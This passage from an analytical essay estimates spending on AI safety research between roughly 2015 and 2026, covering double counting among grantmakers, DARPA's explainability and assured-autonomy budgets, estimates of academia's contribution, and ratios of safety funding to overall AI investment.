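BERI's figure covers December 2018 to November 2019. It is less than the $2 million that BERI gave the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so it must leave out at least part of that transfer. The Long-Term Future Fund's figure combines three rounds. The fund paid out $875,150 in the first (Long-Term Future Fund, *April 2019*, 2019), $415,697 in August, and $466,000 in November, when it made 15 grants (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019).

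Adding all three grantmakers raises the sum by 41%, from $12.48 million to $17.65 million. At least $1.05 million of the increase could already be in the recipients' budgets. The largest part of that is BERI's $600,000 grant to MIRI. The overlap may be larger, because BERI's other grants came to about $1 million and the comparison doesn't list them all.

Some of the remaining increase has nothing to do with AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave at least $360,000 to groups working on longevity, charter cities, environmental law, meditation and food supplies after disasters. It also gave money to CFAR and to LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety among other subjects. How much of the money for those two belongs in the total depends on how AI safety spending is defined.

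Adding Open Philanthropy's grants would double-count much more. MIRI (2019) expected about $2.31 million from the foundation that year. Together with BERI's $600,000, that is almost half of MIRI's $6 million budget. Open Philanthropy also awarded Ought $1 million in 2019. With the grants from Tallinn and the two smaller funds, Ought's awards total $1.3 million. Adding them to the $1 million Ought spent would give $2.3 million.

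BERI's work with CHAI creates a different problem, because BERI employed people who worked with CHAI. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $250,000 to hire engineers for the collaboration, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI ML Engineers* (2019). Open Philanthropy later awarded another $705,000 over two years for the same work. If CHAI included the cost of these employees in its $2 million budget, adding BERI's own spending would count that cost twice. If not, the $12.48 million omits it, because BERI has no line in that figure.

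### How can an estimator avoid this?

The safest rule is to count each dollar at only one layer. An estimator who uses several layers must subtract every payment between counted organisations.

In the Tallinn chain, BERI granted $2 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which then granted $1.8 million of it to others. Adding the two gives $3.8 million, which counts $1.8 million twice. Counting only BERI's grant gives $2 million, and counting only the fund's grants gives $1.8 million, because the fund hadn't yet awarded all of the money. Both avoid double counting, but $1.8 million is closer to what the final recipients received.

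Subtracting the known overlap of $1.05 million from the $17.65 million total for the three grantmakers and the 2019 budgets leaves $16.60 million. That is still too high for AI safety, because it includes unrelated grants and perhaps more overlap through BERI. A better estimate would require a list of every grant, its purpose and the year the recipient spent it. Grant databases rarely record when recipients spent the money.

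Counting only organisations' budgets or only funders' records is easier, but it leaves gaps. Organisations' budgets omit independent researchers. In April 2019, for example, the Long-Term Future Fund gave Alex Turner $30,000 for thesis work on making AI systems easier to correct, and no organisation's budget in the 2019 sum includes it. Funders' records include that grant but omit the safety researchers whom Google paid directly.

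### Is double counting worse than leaving things out?

In the careful estimates, omissions matter far more than double counting. Repeated grants make Farquhar's 2016 total at most $0.24 million too high, but if company researchers cost $600,000 each instead of the $300,000 he assumed, the total is $1.60 million too low. For 2019, MIRI's budget may include $0.32 million that is also counted under AI Impacts, while the missing spending at FHI could be around $4.5 million.

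Todd's $40 million is harder to check because he didn't publish a list of the smaller donors he counted. If he had counted every 2019 grant in the table above as well as the donations that paid for them, that would have added about $5.2 million, or 13% of his total. He says he added up donors, so double counting on that scale is unlikely. His choice to include all of Open Philanthropy's award to OpenAI has about twice the effect, adding $10 million a year.

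Double counting becomes the larger problem when someone adds estimates that were never meant to be combined. Adding Todd's $40 million to the $12.48 million of budgets gives $52.48 million, which counts Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI twice, once as awards and once as MIRI's spending.

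## How much would a wider definition of safety research add?

Adding two American military research programmes would nearly quadruple the 2019 total based on charity and institute budgets. Both aimed to make machine learning easier to understand or trust, which was also a goal of AI safety researchers. The narrow totals leave the programmes out because they had military aims and were not meant to reduce existential risk.

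### Two programmes at DARPA

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds research for the US armed forces. Its Explainable AI programme paid for machine learning systems that could explain their conclusions to users. At the time, most systems gave no explanation, or one that meant little to their users. DARPA planned the programme in 2015 and the research ran for four years from 2017, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues in *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*.

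A second programme, Assured Autonomy, grew out of the first. DARPA (2017) announced it that August as a way to make systems that learn, such as driverless vehicles and drones, more predictable. Engineers could already verify the safety of machines that didn't learn and that worked in familiar surroundings. DARPA wanted similar guarantees for machines that kept learning, along with monitors to detect when conditions no longer resembled the training data. More than two years later, DARPA (2020) wrote that machine learning still lacked the mathematical framework needed for such guarantees.

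Farquhar counted verification research when FLI funded it, so a total that follows his rules excludes Assured Autonomy because of the programme's purpose rather than its subject. The programme's first-year funding was more than twice what FLI awarded in its first round of grants.

DARPA's budgets are easier to assign to a year than a foundation's awards, because the agency asks Congress for money one year at a time. The table gives the two programmes' budgets in millions of dollars. The US federal fiscal year starts in October of the previous calendar year, so fiscal 2019 ran from October 2018 to September 2019.

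| Fiscal year | Explainable AI | Assured Autonomy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11.09 | 0.00 | 11.09 |
| 2018 | 17.45 | 15.70 | 33.15 |
| 2019 | 18.83 | 17.52 | 36.35 |
| Sum | 47.37 | 33.22 | 80.59 |

The 2017 figures come from DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018), and the rest come from its 2019 document of the same title. The 2019 figures date from halfway through that fiscal year, so the final figures may differ slightly. Contractors may also have spent some of the money after the year in which DARPA budgeted it.

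In fiscal 2017, Explainable AI alone had more money than the $10.07 million forecast for the entire field in Farquhar's spreadsheet. In fiscal 2019, the two programmes together had 2.9 times the $12.48 million in the charity comparisons and 91% of Todd's $40 million. Their total for calendar 2019 is about $40 million, the same as Todd's, but only if Congress granted DARPA's full request for fiscal 2020.

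DARPA often got less than it asked for. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2017) requested $23.84 million for Explainable AI in fiscal 2018, but the programme received 27% less. The 2018 document requested $9 million for another programme, on protecting military AI from deception. That programme no longer appeared in the same part of the budget a year later, so an estimator who used requests might have counted money that DARPA never spent on it.

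A definition based on subject also leaves borderline cases. In fiscal 2017 DARPA had $10.3 million for a programme that developed formally verified software for military vehicles and other equipment. This was verification research, but it wasn't about machine learning. Two years later the agency had $19 million for "safe and reliable" software agents that would hunt down malicious programs on other people's computers. Including the verification programme nearly doubles the 2017 figure, and including the software agents raises the 2019 figure by half. Neither is an obvious part of AI safety, but it is hard to write a rule that excludes both and keeps everything in Assured Autonomy.

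The two main programmes add up to much less than total spending on relevant research in the period. Both belonged to one agency in one country, and the table includes nothing from other governments or from universities' own funds. Adding them to Farquhar's totals would cause little double counting, because for most university groups he counted only the FLI grant.

### The estimate for academia

Stephen McAleese, who built the yearly series from grant records, cites an estimate that academia contributed about as much to AI safety as effective altruism did. The estimate comes from *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a July 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a doctoral student who wrote under the name technicalities. The student thought totals such as Farquhar's were too low because they ignored useful work by people outside the movement, and so counted any work that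 helps solve the problem of controlling very advanced AI, whatever the researcher's reasons.

The calculation starts with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. It then estimates the share of their work that is relevant, using four quantities:

- C is the share of AI research that makes systems more capable.
- S is the share that deals with short-term safety.
- CS is the share of capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety.
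- SL is the share of short-term safety research that also helps with long-term safety.

The relevant share is SL × (C × CS + S). The student multiplied this share by the number of researchers and then reduced the result by 80%, assuming that a unit of this work is worth a fifth as much as a unit of work aimed directly at advanced AI.

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of academic AI research is on capabilities, 5% is on short-term safety, and both overlaps are 10%. The relevant share is then 0.10 × (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.05), or 1.3%. For 93,500 researchers, the middle of the range, that is the work of about 1,216 people, or 243 after the discount. The 2019 charity comparison covered about 110 AI researchers by the student's count, so academia would be about twice as large.

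The overlap between short-term and long-term safety matters most, because it multiplies everything else. If it were 1% instead of 10%, the estimate would fall from 243 to 24. But with the 80% discount, academia would match those 110 researchers if only about 0.6% of its AI research were relevant.

The size of the dedicated field is uncertain too. Besides the 110, the student gave counts ranging from 37 people who worked full-time and posted on a specialist forum to 778 names in a database that included many inactive people. Using the illustrative figure of 243 for academia, academia would be more than six times as large as the dedicated field by the lowest count and less than a third as large by the highest.

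The student was confident that academia's contribution was notable but had little confidence in the exact numbers, and warned readers not to trust the model's average results. The student claimed only that the two contributions were of at least the same order of magnitude, which is weaker than McAleese's "roughly equivalent". In a later comment, the student still thought the argument was sound, but that the numbers were wrong.

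Several choices lower the estimate. It excludes companies, other academic disciplines and non-technical research, and it doesn't count academia's contribution through training students or influencing policy. It also excludes FHI, CHAI and similar university groups to avoid counting them on both sides.

### How much does the discount matter?

If the two contributions are equal at a discount of 80%, the comparison at any other discount is easy to work out. The table also shows DARPA's two programmes in fiscal 2019 at each discount.

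| Discount | Academia's contribution as a multiple of effective altruism's | The two DARPA programmes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | $36.4 million |
| 50% | 2.5 | $18.2 million |
| 80% | 1.0 | $7.3 million |
| 90% | 0.5 | $3.6 million |
| 95% | 0.25 | $1.8 million |
| 98% | 0.1 | $0.7 million |

The range in the table is plausible. One commenter on the post thought that work on a relevant topic by someone unaware of existential risk might be only 10% less useful, but wouldn't have been too surprised if it were 98% less useful. Another commenter, Buck, guessed that effective altruists did about 70% of the work, weighted by value, and concluded that the discount should be much higher than 80%. If an 80% discount makes the contributions of effective altruists and everyone else equal, Buck's guess implies a discount of about 91%.

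The post measures researchers' work rather than money, but a very rough conversion is possible if we assume that a unit of work costs the same in academia as in the narrowly defined field. Academia's relevant research, before any discount, would then cost five times the narrow total. For 2019, that is about $62 million using the charity comparisons, or $200 million using Todd's figure. A discounted dollar figure, such as the $7.3 million in the table, is a judgement of what the spending was worth, not an amount spent, so it can't meaningfully be added to MIRI's budget or any other actual expense.

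### McAleese's own range

McAleese also estimated academia's contribution in dollars, in his overview of funding in 2023. His lower bound was $220,000 a year and his upper bound was $64 million, almost 300 times as much. The lower bound includes only academics connected with effective altruism, and the upper bound adds relevant work by all other academics. Open Philanthropy gave AI safety about $46 million in 2023. Including academia would therefore increase that figure by 0.5% or more than double it, depending mostly on whose work is counted.

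McAleese's best guess was $1 million, close to the bottom of the range. He was trying to count only actual AI safety research that effective altruist funders hadn't paid for, and he believed those funders supported most of the academic groups he knew of. This is a sensible way to avoid double counting, but his question was narrower than the student's, so he could accept that academia contributed as much as effective altruism and still enter only $1 million for it.

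McAleese then raised his estimate of academic spending in 2023 from $1 million to $11 million to include a single government programme. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's academic research, planned to spend $10 million on AI safety in each of 2023 and 2024. But $5 million of the programme's $20 million came from Open Philanthropy. If that money was spread evenly over the two years, $2.5 million of the $11 million could also appear in Open Philanthropy's grant records, leaving $8.5 million of additional money.

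None of these amounts can be applied to 2019, because that programme didn't exist then. The gap between the bounds is still a reason for caution about estimates for the earlier years, because it comes mainly from the choice of definition, not from missing accounts.

### Should the wider work count?

One argument for leaving this research out is that governments and universities would have paid for it anyway. That is a good reason when measuring what one movement added, but a poor one when trying to show that a problem is neglected, because donors need to know what other people will do anyway.

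A better argument is that the research doesn't address advanced AI. Buck thought that making such systems safe probably required focused attention, and that people working on something else would rarely solve the core problems. Another commenter said similarly that nobody knew how to write the specification that formal verification would need for an AI that doesn't manipulate people, but accepted that these methods might become useful once safety researchers had worked out what to specify. Assured Autonomy had an easier task, since vehicle collisions are much simpler to define than manipulation, and it could have succeeded without helping with the harder problem.

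Explainable AI faces a similar objection. A commenter who worked on deploying AI in hospitals believed that over 90% of research on explanations had very little value for understanding how models work. Much of it aimed to increase users' trust, which was also one of DARPA's aims. Even if only 10% of the programme was relevant, that would still be $1.9 million in fiscal 2019, about as much as CHAI's budget.

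In favour of including such work, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* lists nine ideas from academia that bear on advanced AI. One is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what someone wants from their behaviour. Another is adversarial training, which makes a system more robust by training it on inputs designed to fool it. The student also noted that 6 of 11 current proposals for aligning advanced AI relied on transparency, a popular subject among academics with no interest in existential risk. But Buck replied that academia had taken about two decades to produce the nine ideas, while the post itself named two from the dedicated field in 2019 alone that seemed more important.

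Commenters also disagreed about whether a wider count would change anyone's priorities. Todd pointed out that most problems benefit from work done for other reasons, so AI safety should drop in a ranking only if it benefits from such work more than other problems do. Another commenter found it strange to call animal welfare well funded because many academics study animals. The student replied that the absolute amount still mattered, because people planning safety research need to know whether thousands of others are about to join them.

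80,000 Hours, where Todd worked, usually counts only people who are deliberately trying to solve a problem. It allows for everyone else when it judges how solvable the problem is. Its example is ageing, where most progress probably comes from biomedical research with other aims. This method justifies a narrow total, but only as one part of the calculation. Someone who quotes the total by itself as evidence that almost nobody is working on AI safety leaves out the work at DARPA and the universities, which the method accounts for under solvability.

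Even the student doubted that the wider count should change the priority of AI safety, because the field would still be tiny compared with the effort to make AI more capable. Publication records support this. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) tracks AI safety research using a database of hundreds of millions of articles. Its *Still a drop in the bucket*, with data to the end of 2023, found that safety research was growing fast but remained a very small part of AI research.

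## How did safety spending compare with all AI research and development?

AI safety received a tiny fraction of the money that went into AI, but estimates of that fraction vary widely. Farquhar's estimate of $6.56 million in safety spending for 2016 equals one dollar for every $183 that the US government invested in AI research that year, or one for every $5,900 that companies invested, on the highest estimate. There is no agreed total for AI research and development in these years, so people used whatever figures they could find, and most of those include a lot of money that didn't pay for research.

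### What do the general figures measure?

The closest figure to pure research spending is the US government's investment of about $1.1 billion in unclassified research and development on AI-related technologies in 2015. Its preliminary estimate for 2016 was $1.2 billion. According to the White House's 2018 fact sheet *Artificial Intelligence for the American People*, the amount had grown by over 40% since 2015, so it must have reached at least $1.5 billion. These figures exclude classified work, spending by other governments and research that companies funded themselves. They may include research only loosely connected to AI, since "AI-related technologies" is a vague category.

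Figures for startup funding are easier to find but are a much less direct measure of research spending. More than 550 AI startups raised $5 billion in 2016, according to CB Insights (2017), a firm that tracks private companies. Startups may spend this money over several years, and they spend it on offices and salespeople as well as research. The count also includes companies that apply AI to some other business. Its largest deal, Volkswagen's $300 million investment in the ride-hailing app Gett, was 46 times Farquhar's total for AI safety. The count excludes research inside large companies such as Google.

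AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* (2017) used the $5 billion figure and put annual growth in funding at around 50%. That rate seems too low, because funding grew more than eightfold between 2012 and 2016, or more than 68% a year. AI Impacts probably spread the rise over five years by mistake. CB Insights put the increase in 2016 alone at about 60%, which implies about $3.1 billion in 2015.

The McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, estimated that investment in AI was between $26 billion and $39 billion in 2016, three times as much as in 2013. Most of this was internal research and development at large digital companies such as Amazon, Baidu and Google. McKinsey's estimate is the only one of these figures that covers the companies with the most money. But research and development at a company like Amazon includes a lot of product work, and the top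 of the range is 50% higher than the bottom.

The usual source for 2018 and 2019 is the AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* reports that AI startups raised $40.4 billion in 2018 and $37.4 billion in 2019 up to 4 November, counting only companies that received more than $400,000. At the same pace, the 2019 total would have been about $44 billion. Self-driving vehicles received the most, $7.7 billion over the two years.

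The AI Index also reports a broader total of over $70 billion for 2019. It adds $34 billion of mergers and acquisitions, $5 billion of stock-market listings and $2 billion of minority stakes to the startup funding, according to VentureBeat's *AI Index 2019 assesses global AI research, investment, and impact* (2019). This total is a poor guide to research spending. When one company buys another, the money goes to the previous owners, who can spend it on anything. The same series counts the 2014 stock-market listing of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, as AI investment. Stanford HAI acknowledged that there was no agreed way to label AI investment, and that some startups in such data might only use AI or have nothing to do with it.

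Even counts of the same kind of deal differ. CB Insights counted $22.1 billion in funding for AI startups in 2018 and $26.6 billion in 2019, according to VentureBeat's *AI startup funding hit new high of $26.6 billion in 2019* (2020). The AI Index figure for 2018 is 83% higher than the CB Insights figure for that year.

The American government's figures also became harder to compare. Stanford HAI expected federal spending on AI research to reach $4.98 billion in fiscal 2020, more than four times the 2015 figure. About $4.0 billion of that was for defence. Bloomberg Government analysts produced the defence figure by searching the Pentagon's research budget for AI-related keywords, which turned up 346 budget lines. Cornillie (2019), in *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget*, questioned whether all the growth was real, since agencies could improve their chances of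 funding by calling more of their programmes AI.

In fiscal 2020, non-defence agencies adopted a standard method that separates research mainly about AI from research mainly about something else, such as robots or data management. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, requested $3.32 billion for AI for fiscal 2025, of which only $1.95 billion was for work mainly about AI.

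### What were the ratios?

The table below compares Farquhar's totals with the general figures for the same years.

| Year | AI safety | General figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $3.28 million | US federal research, $1.1 billion | 1 to 335 |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | Startup funding, about $3.1 billion | 1 to 950 |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | US federal research, $1.2 billion | 1 to 183 |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | Startup funding, $5 billion | 1 to 760 |
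| 2016 | $6.56 million | McKinsey's low estimate, $26 billion | 1 to 4,000 |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | McKinsey's high estimate, $39 billion | 1 to 5,900 |

The ratio of safety spending to all AI spending depends far more on which estimate of all AI spending is used than on any error in Farquhar's count of safety spending. Using McKinsey's high estimate instead of federal research spending makes the 2016 ratio 32 times more extreme. Doubling Farquhar's assumed cost of a company researcher only changes the ratio based on startup spending from 1 to 760 to about 1 to 610.

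The safety total for 2019 is much less certain, so the next table uses both the $12.48 million of budgets in the charity comparisons and Todd's figure of $40 million.

| General figure | Amount | Ratio with $12.48 million | Ratio with $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal research, fiscal 2020 | $4.98 billion | 1 to 400 | 1 to 125 |
| Startup funding, CB Insights | $26.6 billion | 1 to 2,130 | 1 to 665 |
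| Startup funding to 4 November, AI Index | $37.4 billion | 1 to 3,000 | 1 to 935 |
| All private investment, AI Index | Over $70 billion | 1 to 5,600 | 1 to 1,750 |

The federal row is approximate because fiscal 2020 began in October 2019. The charity budgets for 2018 total $7.78 million, or $1 for every $5,200 of the AI Index's $40.4 billion for that year. With Todd's three-year average instead of the charity budgets, the ratio is about 1 to 1,000.

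The charity budgets exaggerate the gap between safety spending and all AI research and development because they omit large parts of the safety field. Todd's total, however, counts OpenAI money as safety spending when most of it probably belongs under general AI research and development.

The two tables don't show a reliable trend. With CB Insights' figures, the startup ratio goes from 1 to 760 in 2016 to either 1 to 2,130 or 1 to 665 in 2019, so safety either fell far behind or gained slightly. But neither 2019 safety total covers the same things as Farquhar's. CB Insights' series also jumps from $5 billion in 2016 to $16.8 billion in 2017, while the number of deals rises from 658 to about 1,700, probably because the firm had begun to count more companies.

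Shorter periods with consistent figures are more informative. From 2017 to 2019, startup funding grew by 58%, while safety organisations' budgets grew about 2.3-fold. The safety figure compares 2017 with 2018 and 2018 with 2019, each time counting only organisations with budgets for both years, and uses MIRI's tax returns for 2017. This suggests that safety spending was catching up, at least among the charities and institutes. In 2016, Farquhar's totals grew by 100% and startup funding by about 60%, but that difference could disappear if FLI's grants were dated differently.

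### How did people use these comparisons?

80,000 Hours regularly made this comparison when arguing for work on AI risk. In a profile of the problem, Wiblin wrote that billions of dollars went into making AI more powerful, while fewer than 100 people worldwide worked on making it safe. This compares dollars with people, so it doesn't give a ratio of spending. At Farquhar's figure of $300,000 a year per company researcher, 100 people would cost $30 million a year, but most safety researchers cost less than $300,000.

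80,000 Hours also compared spending. Sadoff's *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area* quotes its claim that developing AI received "over 100 times as much" money as reducing the risks, which received about $9 million. One hundred times $9 million is $900 million, less than the US government alone was investing in AI research, so the claim was true and very cautious. Startup funding would have supported "over 500 times", and McKinsey's range "over 2,000 times". The organisation's later guide, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, compared around $50 million for reducing the risks in 2020 with "billions" for developing AI, which is also cautious but too vague to show whether the gap was growing.

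Other comparisons were wrong. Conn (2015), in *Pentagon Seeks $12 -$15 Billion for AI Weapons Research*, wrote on FLI's website that a new $15 million AI centre at Cambridge and the $1 billion pledged to OpenAI were small compared with what the Pentagon wanted for AI weapons. But the Reuters report that Conn quoted described a request to pay for war gaming, experimentation and demonstrations. The amount was more than ten times what the government spent on all unclassified AI research in 2015, so most of it was almost certainly for things other than AI research. Comparing Farquhar's 2015 total with even the low end of the request, $12 billion, would give a ratio of 1 to 3,700, eleven times as extreme as the ratio for federal research.

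More than a year later, AI Impacts still mistakenly listed the Pentagon request as money for "AI weapon technology". The same page included a Chinese plan to create a $15 billion AI market by 2018, which is a target for the size of an industry rather than a research budget. AI Impacts called its data provisional and warned that the page left out public research outside the United States and private funding other than startup deals.

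### Were the two sides alike?

Most of the ratios compare different things. Farquhar counted spending on research and related work, while the startup figures include everything investors put into whole businesses. McKinsey's summary doesn't separate research from product development, but if, for illustration, only a tenth of its range had paid for research, the 2016 ratio would be between 1 to 400 and 1 to 600.

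University grants allow a fairer comparison. The National Science Foundation expected to spend $194.9 million in 2016 on Information and Intelligent Systems, the part of its computer science budget that includes AI. Farquhar's figure for technical safety research at universities that year was $1.22 million, a ratio of 1 to 160. If a third of the foundation's money for this area went to the programme closest to AI, a rough assumption quoted by AI Impacts, the ratio is about 1 to 53. Both figures consist mainly of research grants, but Farquhar's includes some to universities outside the United States, and the foundation was far from the only source of AI grants.

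Comparisons within individual labs are also fair, because safety and other research there had similar costs. By Farquhar's estimates, safety accounted for about one dollar in 213 at DeepMind in 2016 and one in 25 at OpenAI. The gap looks far larger for companies as a whole. His three company teams cost $1.60 million, between 1/16,000 and 1/24,000 of the spending in McKinsey's range, but this comparison again includes all the product development at companies such as Amazon.

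The fairer comparisons therefore give ratios between 1:25 and about 1:210. Safety's share is still small, but the 1:5,900 ratio mostly reflects the size of the technology industry.

### Does a small ratio show neglect?

Todd argues in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that an extra person can have the most impact on problems that are big, solvable and neglected. Low spending on AI safety is consistent with neglect. If the whole field had only $6.56 million in 2016, a good deal of useful work was probably still unfunded.

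The ratio is less informative than it seems. If AI startups had raised $10 billion in 2016 instead of $5 billion, and safety spending had stayed the same, the ratio would have been 1:1,520 instead of 1:760, but the list of unfunded safety projects would have been much the same. General AI spending matters to the argument only if it changes how much safety work is needed, or how soon.

There are good reasons to think this comparison matters. Money spent on capabilities can bring dangerous systems closer, leaving less time for safety research, and it produces more systems to test and monitor. Governments have taken up a version of this argument. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Singapore organised an international meeting in May 2026 to encourage enough investment in safety research to keep pace with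 advances in capabilities.

But the need for safety research doesn't rise in proportion to all AI investment. Gett's $300 million didn't create a need for more work on superintelligence. Some safety research also costs the same however large the industry becomes. If someone finds a reliable way to make an AI system accept correction, other developers can use the method without paying to discover it again. Testing costs do grow, because every new model needs its own tests. Much of the money in the 2014 to 2019 totals paid for basic research, so proportional growth is a weaker standard for those years than for a field that mostly tests commercial models.

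Sadoff objected to the comparison because the cost of making good policy varies immensely, which makes spending in a parallel field a poor way to judge whether a field is neglected. On this view, $9 million wasn't necessarily too little just because AI developers had far more. This is a fair criticism of the ratio, but $9 million may still have been too little.

Comparing safety spending with spending on other problems avoids some of these difficulties. Todd puts philanthropic spending at $6 billion to $10 billion a year on climate change, about $1 billion on preventing pandemics and about $400 million on ending factory farming. The two 2019 totals for AI safety are 3% and 10% of the factory farming figure, which is for a later year. These comparisons are more useful to a donor choosing between problems because they cover efforts to solve each one, but they don't account for how large each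 problem is or how much money could help.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to estimate how much should be spent on reducing AI risk. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) summarizes his paper. American policymakers value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. If AI poses at least that much risk over the next decade, heavy spending could be worthwhile. Jones concludes that the United States should spend between 1% and 8% of its national income on reducing the risk, which the summary puts at roughly $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. The two ranges don't quite match, because if $290 billion is 1%, then $1.5 trillion is only about 5%.

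Jones's method requires estimates of the size of the risk and how much spending would reduce it, but not a figure for general AI spending. People disagree far more about those two estimates than about total safety spending in 2019. Anyone who accepts his range would think safety was badly underfunded whether that total was $12.5 million or $40 million.

### The ratio in 2025

By 2025, safety spending and total spending on AI research and development had both grown greatly. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists about $550 million in grants for that year, of which $400 million came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Many of the figures are best guesses. The total could be too high, because some grants may appear twice, or too low, because Coefficient Giving's amount covers only its public grants.

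Private investment in AI reached $344.7 billion in 2025, and total corporate investment, which includes acquisitions, reached $581.7 billion, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), citing Stanford HAI's latest AI Index. Safety grants therefore equaled about 1/630 of private investment and 1/1,060 of total corporate investment. Todd's $40 million estimate, also based on grants, equaled about 1/1,100 of AI startup funding in 2019, if the AI Index's part-year figure is extrapolated to the full year. Safety funding seems to have grown relative to AI investment, though the AI Index now counts only investments above $1.5 million and Todd counted only donors from one movement.

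Both years' figures leave out what the largest companies spend on their own research. Our World in Data says in *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026) that the AI Index series excludes publicly traded companies and all internal spending on research or infrastructure. Another series, from CSET, has the same gaps, and Our World in Data cautions in *Private investment in artificial intelligence* (2026) that this series understates total spending on AI. The safety grant figures also leave out spending on the companies' own safety teams, but that is likely to be much smaller than the spending missing from the AI figures.

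The bulletin lists about $1.8 billion of expected safety grants for 2026, more than three times the 2025 amount. Most of the increase would come from Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation. If they give that much, safety's share will rise again unless private investment in AI also more than triples.
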